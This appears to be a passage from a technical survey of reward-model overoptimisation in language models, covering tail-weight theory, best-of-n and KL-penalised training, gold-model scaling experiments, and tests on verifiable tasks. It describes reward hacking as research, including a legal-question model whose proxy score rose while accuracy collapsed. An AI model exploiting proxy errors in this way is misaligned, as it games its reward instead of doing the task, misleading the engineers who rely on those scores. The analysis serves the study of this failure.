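To see why, suppose true values are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A good candidate passes the threshold $t$ if its error is at least $t-1$, and a bad one if its error is at least $t+1$. The threshold separates good candidates from bad ones only to the extent that these events differ in probability. The table gives the expected true value of an accepted candidate for three kinds of error: standard normal, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which an error exceeds $z$ with probability $z^{-3}$ for $z\ge1$.

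| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

With normal error, a score of 10 is hundreds of millions of times more likely to come from a good candidate than a bad one, because the good candidate needs an error of 9 and the bad one needs a much rarer error of 11. With exponential error, an error two points larger is 7.4 times rarer at any threshold, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law error, an error of 101 is almost as common as an error of 99. Candidates score above 100 because of a huge error, which is equally likely to fall on a good candidate or a bad one.

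Best-of-n has the same limit when scores vary continuously. Its expected true value is a weighted average of the expected true values from accepting the top 10%, the top 1% and so on, and the weights shift to smaller fractions as n grows.

The word "catastrophic" overstates the result. With independent error, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the accepted candidates can't be worse on average than the base distribution. The agent loses only what moderate selection had gained. This is still serious when the base distribution is unacceptable, as when a language model's unselected outputs are often harmful. But independent error cannot explain a result like that of the three outputs, where the true value ends far below its starting point.

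Conversely, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true values have no upper bound, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues show that when a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can fail to keep a model from exploiting the proxy's errors. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

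The construction gives extra probability only to extreme scores. Under the same power law, a score exceeds 10,000 once in $10^{12}$ outputs. If the model instead produces such a score once in a thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by at least $0.001\times 10{,}000 = 10$. The divergence is about $0.001\times\log 10^9$, minus a small correction, or 0.02 nats. Repeating the construction with scores above a million, produced once in 100,000 outputs, again adds at least 10 to the average, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same two changes would each require a divergence of about 10 nats or more, because extreme scores start out much rarer.

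In the first case the model has changed one output in a thousand. If true values lie in a limited range, their average can move by at most a thousandth of that range. The average proxy score rises greatly, but the KL divergence is close to zero and the typical output is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues extend the result from abstract distributions to language models, using the facts that a model generates text one token at a time and that the score depends only on the finished text.

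For light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence limits the change in the average score. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true values have no upper bound, the best solution of the penalised problem can reach any desired true value if the penalty is weak enough.

The result for heavy tails proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow in ordinary penalised training, so the true value could grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed, which some engineers do by adjusting the penalty. Once the average score is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does. This last claim rests on a toy model, not a theorem. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic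 Goodhart. Such a reward can still be overoptimised, as the bounded scores of the three outputs show.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

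Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so the experiments also included a search that alters tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection of high-scoring outputs raises the average far more for the same divergence. The search found no output of the kind the theorem needs, with an enormous score and little added divergence.

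This is moderate evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. Kwa and colleagues infer the tails of the errors from the tails of the scores, which the experiment measured. This is reasonable because two heavy-tailed quantities rarely add up to a light-tailed one. But 16,000 samples are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one text in a million, and one search method may miss flaws that longer training would find. Kwa and colleagues also expect that errors in practice are not independent of true value, so light tails alone would not make a reward model safe to optimise.

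### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach similar conclusions. They keep only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and calculate the correlation between proxy and goal within that group, to test whether the proxy is still informative there. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation is near zero and a strong one if it is negative.

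In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's first case, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Above a certain score, the proxy and the goal have exactly zero correlation, and the expected value of the goal stays constant at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, or 0.58 if it averages 1. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation among top scores becomes negative. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough rule that selection becomes counterproductive when the selected fraction is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, that ratio is about 14%, so by this rule it is counterproductive to select less than the top 14%. This limit does not apply to normally distributed errors.

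The correlation between proxy score and true value among top candidates can mislead, however. With independent normal errors, it also falls to zero, though very slowly, while the expected true value keeps rising. The top candidates have similar scores, so the small differences between them carry little information about which is better, even though their true values are high on average.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore defines the cases partly by what happens to the goal. In a benign case, the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. In a weak case, the expected goal stays below its maximum by a fixed amount. In a strong case, the expected goal falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, there is no Goodhart effect if the correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum. "Strong" thus has different meanings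 in the two papers, and the same error distribution can receive both labels.

| Independent error | Expected goal as selection grows | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a normal goal | keeps rising | very weak | benign |
| Exponential, with a bounded goal | rises, then stays constant | weak | weak |
| Power law, with a bounded goal | rises, then returns to the base average | strong | weak |

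Only the power law produces overoptimisation in the sense used here.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main aim is to drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. They first let the two be jointly normal, with variances $a$ for the goal and $b$ for the error and covariance $c$. Among candidates with scores above a high threshold $t$, the expected goal is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t$$

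The covariance of goal and proxy is $a+c$. If the goal varies more than the error, $a+c$ is positive and the goal rises without limit as selection gets harder. If $a+c$ were negative, any selection on the proxy would lower the goal. Jointly normal variables can therefore produce steady improvement or steady decline, but not improvement followed by decline.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors are more likely when the goal is low. In the simplest version, the error of a candidate with goal $g$ is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean $1/g$, so a candidate with a goal of 0.01 has an average error of 101. Across all candidates, the errors have a heavy tail, and the worst candidates get the highest scores. Among candidates that score above 100, the average goal is about 0.01, compared with 1 in the base distribution.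 Harder selection drives the average goal towards its minimum of zero, which independent error cannot do. When they give the error a lighter tail within this family, the goal falls even faster, because a very large error then requires an even lower goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which selection drives the expected goal to minus infinity even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and the tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. Checking the proxy for bias and unequal variance would not reveal the problem.

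### Independence, bounded errors and tail weight

Limit theorems can make strong selection look safe when the error is bounded or light-tailed. A bounded error that is independent of the true value is harmless in the limit. The very highest scores require both the largest possible error and an excellent true value, so the best candidates are eventually selected.

Even when the proxy's error is bounded and independent of quality, the expected true value can fall over a wide range of n before it recovers. Suppose that true values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a software bug adds 10 points to the score of 1% of answers, chosen at random. Best-of-n raises the expected true value from 0.50 to 0.88 at n = 15. As n grows further, the draws more often include exactly one answer with the bug, which is selected whatever its quality, and the expected true value falls to 0.70 around n = 175.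 At larger n, the draws usually include several such answers and the best of them is selected. The expected true value recovers to 0.90 at n = 1,000, but an agent limited to 200 draws gains nothing from this recovery.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee protection either. If true values are again +1 and −1, and 99% of the errors are standard normal and 1% are exponential with mean 10, the overall error distribution is still light-tailed. The expected true value of an accepted candidate is 0.90 at a threshold of 2, 0.64 at a threshold of 3 and 0.10 at a threshold of 10, and it stays at 0.10 for higher thresholds. A heavy tail would bring it back to zero, but for most purposes the difference hardly matters. The damage depends on the shape of the error distribution at scores the agent can reach, whereas tail weight describes only the limit of infinitely high scores.

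Independence matters more than either of the other premises, because without it even a bounded, light-tailed error can take the true value well below its base average. This happens with the three outputs and with the ten actions in the Arbital example, where the worst actions had the noisiest estimates. There is good reason to expect dependent errors in learned proxies. For instance, when a proxy rewards length beyond the point where length helps, the extra length makes an answer both worse and more overrated. Theorems about independent error cover a mild version of the problem, so they can be used to show that a proxy is dangerous but not that a real one is safe.

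### How often the curve can turn

In the usual picture of overoptimisation, the true value rises to a single peak and then declines. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that best-of-n can produce only this shape and three others. Their theorem concerns any method with one setting that controls selection pressure, provided that a higher setting shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a sufficiently regular way. Best-of-n meets this condition. The theorem states that for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes:

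- Monotonic improvement, in which more selection always helps.
- Reward hacking, in which the true reward rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking, in which it falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline, in which any selection does harm.

The examples above show three of these patterns. Independent normal error gives monotonic improvement, the example with three outputs gives reward hacking, and Wahi's proxy with the common error gives immediate decline. Reward grokking would occur if the proxy overrated many mediocre outputs but still gave its highest scores to the best ones.

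As stated, however, the theorem is false. The software bug is a counterexample, since the true value there rises, falls and rises again. A simpler one needs no random errors. Let the true value be 1 for outputs between quantiles 0.4 and 0.6 of the proxy ranking and for those above quantile 0.95, and 0 for all others. The winner's quantile lies below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so

$$v_n = 0.6^n - 0.4^n + 1 - 0.95^n$$

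For n = 1 to 5 this gives 0.250, 0.298, 0.295, 0.289 and 0.294, and it then rises towards 1. The true value is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires, and the curve changes direction twice. A second peak needs only a proxy that is right about the very best outputs, wrong about those just below them, and right about the middle.

The proof by Khalaf and colleagues misapplies a theorem of Samuel Karlin on how averaging limits the number of sign changes. They write the slope of the curve as an average of a function that changes sign once. Karlin's theorem requires that function to stay fixed as the selection pressure varies, but their function changes with it.

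Part of the result still holds under the stronger assumption that $m(u)$, the average true value at each proxy quantile, turns at most once. Subtracting any constant from $m$ then leaves a fixed function with at most two sign changes. Karlin's theorem does apply to this function, so $v_n$ also turns at most once. The three outputs satisfy the assumption, since their true values are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 in order of score.

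Khalaf and colleagues also offer a test that distinguishes the regimes by whether the true reward rises or falls at the very bottom and the very top of the proxy ranking. The slope at the bottom is a poor guide, because an agent that draws one candidate already samples the whole ranking evenly. If the true reward at quantile $u$ is $u(1-u)^3$, it rises at the bottom and is flat at the top, so the test classifies it as monotonic improvement. But the expected true reward falls from 0.050 at n = 1 to 0.033 at n = 2 and continues to fall.

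These corrections matter when choosing n by experiment. If the curve can turn only once, the search for the best n can stop at the first measured decline. Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning n relies on this property. Without it, the first peak may not be the highest, and a curve still rising at the largest n tested may fall at the next.

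## Measuring the effect with a known stand-in for the objective

Theory can describe which proxies would cause overoptimisation, but only measurement can show whether a reward model in use is one of them. According to Gao and colleagues, measuring this with human labels is expensive. Estimating how often people prefer one set of answers to another takes many labels, the differences are often small, and a full curve needs estimates at many levels of selection pressure. To avoid this expense, they used a large reward model in place of people in their 2022 experiments.

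### A reward model in place of people

The large model, called the gold model, defines the true objective. It scores pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counts as preferred. The researchers train a smaller reward model on these preferences alone, then use it to select answers and record both models' scores as selection pressure grows. The gold score gives the true value, which nobody could see in ordinary use. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small model imitating a large gold model simulates a large proxy imitating people's still more complex judgements.

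Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the language model that wrote the answers usually had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 10% of them for validation. The labels contained no noise, because they always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.

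One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results on single prompts are this erratic, so the curves below average over many prompts.

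### Two fitted laws

On average, the gold score first rose and then fell as selection pressure grew. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting model's average gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

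$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Its formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested fitted and extrapolated worse.

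One reason to use the square root is that, with normal scores, the true value of the chosen answer is almost a straight line in $d$. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, that value divided by $d$ stays between 0.92 and 0.95 from n = 10 to n = 10,000. The second term of each formula measures the departure from a straight line.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. But the extrapolation was modest in $d$, which grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large $d$, because it falls without limit, whereas the expected true value under best-of-n approaches the average true value of the outputs that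 the proxy ranks highest.

The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores. Their fits underestimated those scores at high divergence, so the laws predict the true value better than they predict how far it falls short of the proxy's score.

The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of the divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the scores but reaches a higher gold peak.

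### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed generator, the best-of-n constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit every size and only $\beta$ changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons to beat chance, although the researchers mention internal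 results that contradict this. They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

The size of the generator mattered less than expected, though the comparison covered only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

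A KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence. The penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, and therefore a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, a penalty can prevent overoptimisation by keeping the model near its starting point, but it doesn't improve the best gold score a given proxy can produce.

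### Reading the two constants

Gao and colleagues relate the constants to variants of Goodhart's law. They measure regressional Goodhart, the ordinary selection of favourable noise, as the proxy's slope minus $\alpha$, because proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to $d$. In the example with normal errors, the proxy's slope is about 1.9 and the true value's is about 0.94, so about half of the apparent gain is noise. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves the answers outside the range the proxy learned to score. If so, $\beta$ falls for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar answers better.

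This reading is plausible, but the curves don't prove it. Independent normal error can't produce a decline, but unfamiliar answers, heavy-tailed noise, or errors that are larger for bad answers all could. Separating these causes would require examining the winning answers and the proxy's errors on them.

The same formula predicts a benefit from retraining. Suppose engineers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages of reinforcement learning and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

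$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining in $k$ stages thus adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of stages adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but the loss included in $\alpha$ remains. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it. They expect the formula to stop holding when the stages become very short. It must fail at some point, because otherwise enough retraining would raise the score without limit.

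### How much gain the comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments showed that more data helps but did not yield a clean law for how much it helps. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a law from a simple model and tests it with a larger gold model.

Their model has a stock of possible answers whose true values are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is admissible for a given prompt with probability $p$. An agent sees the results of $M$ comparisons between answers, chosen without knowledge of their values, and then picks an admissible answer. If its choices have a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a base rule that ignores value, its average gain $\Delta$ over that rule satisfies

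$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the divergence and once by the data. A standard inequality in information theory says that the average of any quantity under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the second. Apply it to $t$ times the chosen answer's excess over the mean, for any $t>0$. Under the base rule, the average exponential is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

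$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the second bound, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The agent has learned nothing about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the largest excess value among the compared answers that are admissible, or zero if none is above the mean. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, which gives

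$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the logarithm of the right-hand side. Choosing the best $t$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Neither argument depends on how the agent learns from the comparisons, so the bound holds for every proxy trained on them, with or without label noise.

For 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the data limit is $5.16\,\sigma$. For $p=0.001$ it is $3.58\,\sigma$, so a thousandfold drop in relevance lowers the limit by less than a third. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of at most 8.0 nats, which limits its gain to $4.00\,\sigma$. This divergence limit is tighter than the data limit when $p=1$, but looser when $p=0.001$.

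Aouad and colleagues also show that an agent can come close to the bound by comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. With 300,000 comparisons it can rank 774 answers. If all of them are admissible and the divergence is large enough, the best is worth about $3.2\,\sigma$ more than average. As the budgets grow, the upper bound is at most about $\sqrt2$ times the guaranteed gain.

The proxy in this construction is the posterior mean of each answer's true value given the comparisons. As with Smith and Winkler's posterior means, the expected true value of whatever the agent picks equals its expected proxy score. A larger divergence budget can't lower the highest proxy score the agent can reach, so in this theory the expected true value levels off rather than declines. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget near $\log(pM)$ and warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation, but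 that risk comes from imperfectly trained proxies, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. These answers formed 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

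They used two selection methods, best-of-n and reweighting the 8,192 answers in proportion to the exponential of their proxy scores. The reweighting approximates the ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning without any training. In some runs they replaced the exact labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

The peak gold score grew far more slowly than the data. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, while a line in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3% and a line in $M$ 57.1%. The comparison with $\log M$ was much closer:

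| Proxy | Labels | Method | Fit with √log M (R²) | Fit with log M (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 |

For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, but the difference was not statistically significant with either noisy or exact labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an R² between 0.970 and 0.989, and statistical tests favoured it over $\log M$. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because, over this range, a linear function of one fits the other with an R² of about 0.998. The experiments therefore give strong evidence for logarithmic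 growth but much weaker evidence for the square root.

Either way, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If the square-root law still held, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

The theory explains the shape of this growth better than its size. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain in the experiment, because none of the compared answers belonged to the test prompts. The proxies succeeded by learning features that good answers to different prompts share, and $p$ is only a rough stand-in for this generalisation. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so greater variety may account for part of the benefit. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, since low scores had a longer tail than high ones for the four prompts examined.

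The fitted law also describes only the peak. Finding the peak required gold scores, which an engineer with a hidden objective doesn't have. Two proxies with equal peaks could decline at very different rates afterwards, so an engineer who chose n without gold scores would get different results from them.

### Why errors at the top do the damage

Average accuracy on ordinary answers can hide the errors that matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a proxy that only rearranges the true ranking. True values and proxy scores are both uniform between 0 and 1, and each score depends only on the true value. For penalised reinforcement learning with penalty $\beta$, the KL divergence is then the same for every such proxy, and the expected true value is

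$$\frac{\int_0^1 m(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $m(u)$ is the true value of the output at proxy quantile $u$. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially towards the top of the ranking, so errors there cost far more than errors at the bottom.

Compare two faulty proxies. One reverses the order of the worse half of the outputs and ranks the better half correctly, while the other does the opposite. Each has a correlation of 0.75 with the true value and orders 75% of random pairs correctly. The formula gives these expected true values:

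| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two faulty proxies have the same average accuracy, but under optimisation one soon does as well as the correct proxy, while the other loses almost all its gains. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly can approach the ideal result at moderate divergence.

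The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the true value, so two equally good answers always receive the same score. This excludes some of the most likely errors, including random noise and a preference for length. A correct ranking is also sufficient only for some methods. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

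Training a proxy to separate the best answers is difficult because they are rare in the base distribution. Zhang and colleagues took such answers from stronger language models and used them to improve rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and added criteria that distinguished them. A smaller model then checked which criteria each new answer met, and the weighted share of criteria met was the proxy score for reinforcement learning.

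On medical prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred answers from a model trained with the original rubrics over a reference model's answers 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and four diverse pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. In longer training runs on medical and financial prompts, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while the decline came much later with rubrics refined using diverse pairs.

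Accuracy among strong answers rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 45.8% with one excellent pair and 49.2% with four. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Accuracy among weaker answers changed less, from 66.2% to 66.7% with one pair and 68.9% with four. This pattern fits the theory, but making the four pairs more diverse improved the training results while slightly lowering accuracy among strong answers, to 47.9%, so something other than that accuracy must also have helped.

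GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the trained model's improvement may partly reflect GPT-4.1's biases rather than better medical answers. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which suggests that some of the improvement did come from better answers.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold-model design remains in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to compare three proxies under best-of-n, up to n = 405. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry proxy gave the highest scores to the answers it chose, but those answers received the lowest scores from the gold model. The design suits this kind of comparison because the same gold model scores every method.

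A gold model is less suitable for predicting how people would judge the answers, because it is itself a learned proxy and selection can push answers into regions where it is unreliable too. In the riddle, for example, the gold model of Gao and colleagues wrongly scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so the apparent recovery at n = 30,000 was an error in the gold model's scoring.

The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. If both models overrate confident nonsense, the gold score keeps rising while people would judge the answers to be getting worse. Aouad and colleagues used models from different families, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

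Human labels are also less consistent than gold labels because people often disagree, as they did about the Reddit summaries. The noisy labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment imitate this disagreement, but the errors in those labels are independent. A bias shared by many labellers would push the proxy in one direction, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

These omissions mostly make the measured damage too small. However, some of the proxies in the early experiments were tiny and had small training sets, which may have exaggerated the damage. The constants of the fitted laws therefore shouldn't be applied to a current system. The method can still be used, and so, with more caution, can the finding that larger proxies and more comparisons raise the peak.

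### Tests with exact answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so the judge need not be a learned model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the accuracy of the selected answers clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2 and ending about 6 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, selection reduced accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 points.

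The same researchers tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each. None showed a statistically clear decline when it scored the question and answer together. One showed a 6-point decline between n = 4 and n = 256 when it was given only the answer. That decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question, so the altered format may have caused it.

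Overoptimisation was much rarer here than in the gold-model experiments. The reward models were newer and mostly larger, but the searches were also much shorter than 60,000 draws. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking can change the expected result of best-of-n by at most $n\delta$ times the range of true values. An error confined to the top 0.01% of answers therefore has almost no effect on the expected result at n = 32 but may dominate it at n = 60,000.

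They also compared ways of predicting where a limit on n would help. Ranking cases by how poorly the reward model performed among the top-scoring answers put a harmful case above a harmless one 98% of the time. Ranking them by low overall accuracy did so 97% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Errors among the top-scoring answers cause the decline, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but the reward models in this collection that performed poorly on those answers were usually poor overall as well.

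Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how the two kinds of accuracy can come apart. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct and incorrect answers be normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. Selection helps at first if $\mu_c>\mu_w$, but if $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, incorrect answers eventually win. The two maxima draw level at roughly

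$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With means one point apart and $\sigma_c=1$, this is about 7 for $\sigma_w=1.5$, about 3,000 for $\sigma_w=1.25$ and about 270,000 for $\sigma_w=1.2$. The formula is approximate and doesn't locate the best n exactly, but it shows why a small difference in spread that goes unnoticed in a short test can decide the result of a long one.

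Reinforcement learning can go wrong in ways that best-of-n can't, because it changes what the model writes. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with known yes-or-no answers. Their hand-written proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. During training, the average proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

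Nearly all of this fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%, because the model filled its limit of 256 tokens before it reached the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space. The size of the loss also depends on how researchers score missing answers, which they must decide even when they have an exact answer key. With one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for none, the average score falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03.

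## Exhaustive search for the proxy's maximum

The largest search in the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues compared 60,000 answers to each prompt. A language model wrote all of them, so most were readable English. An exhaustive search doesn't need a model to generate candidates, so it can return a text that no language model would write.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) distinguishes two reasons why a translation program can return a bad sentence. A search error occurs when the program misses the sentence that its own scoring, the proxy, ranks highest. A model error is a mistake in the scoring itself. Exhaustive search removes all search errors, leaving only model errors. This doesn't always improve the translation, because the highest-ranked sentence may be bad, and a search that misses it may return a better one.

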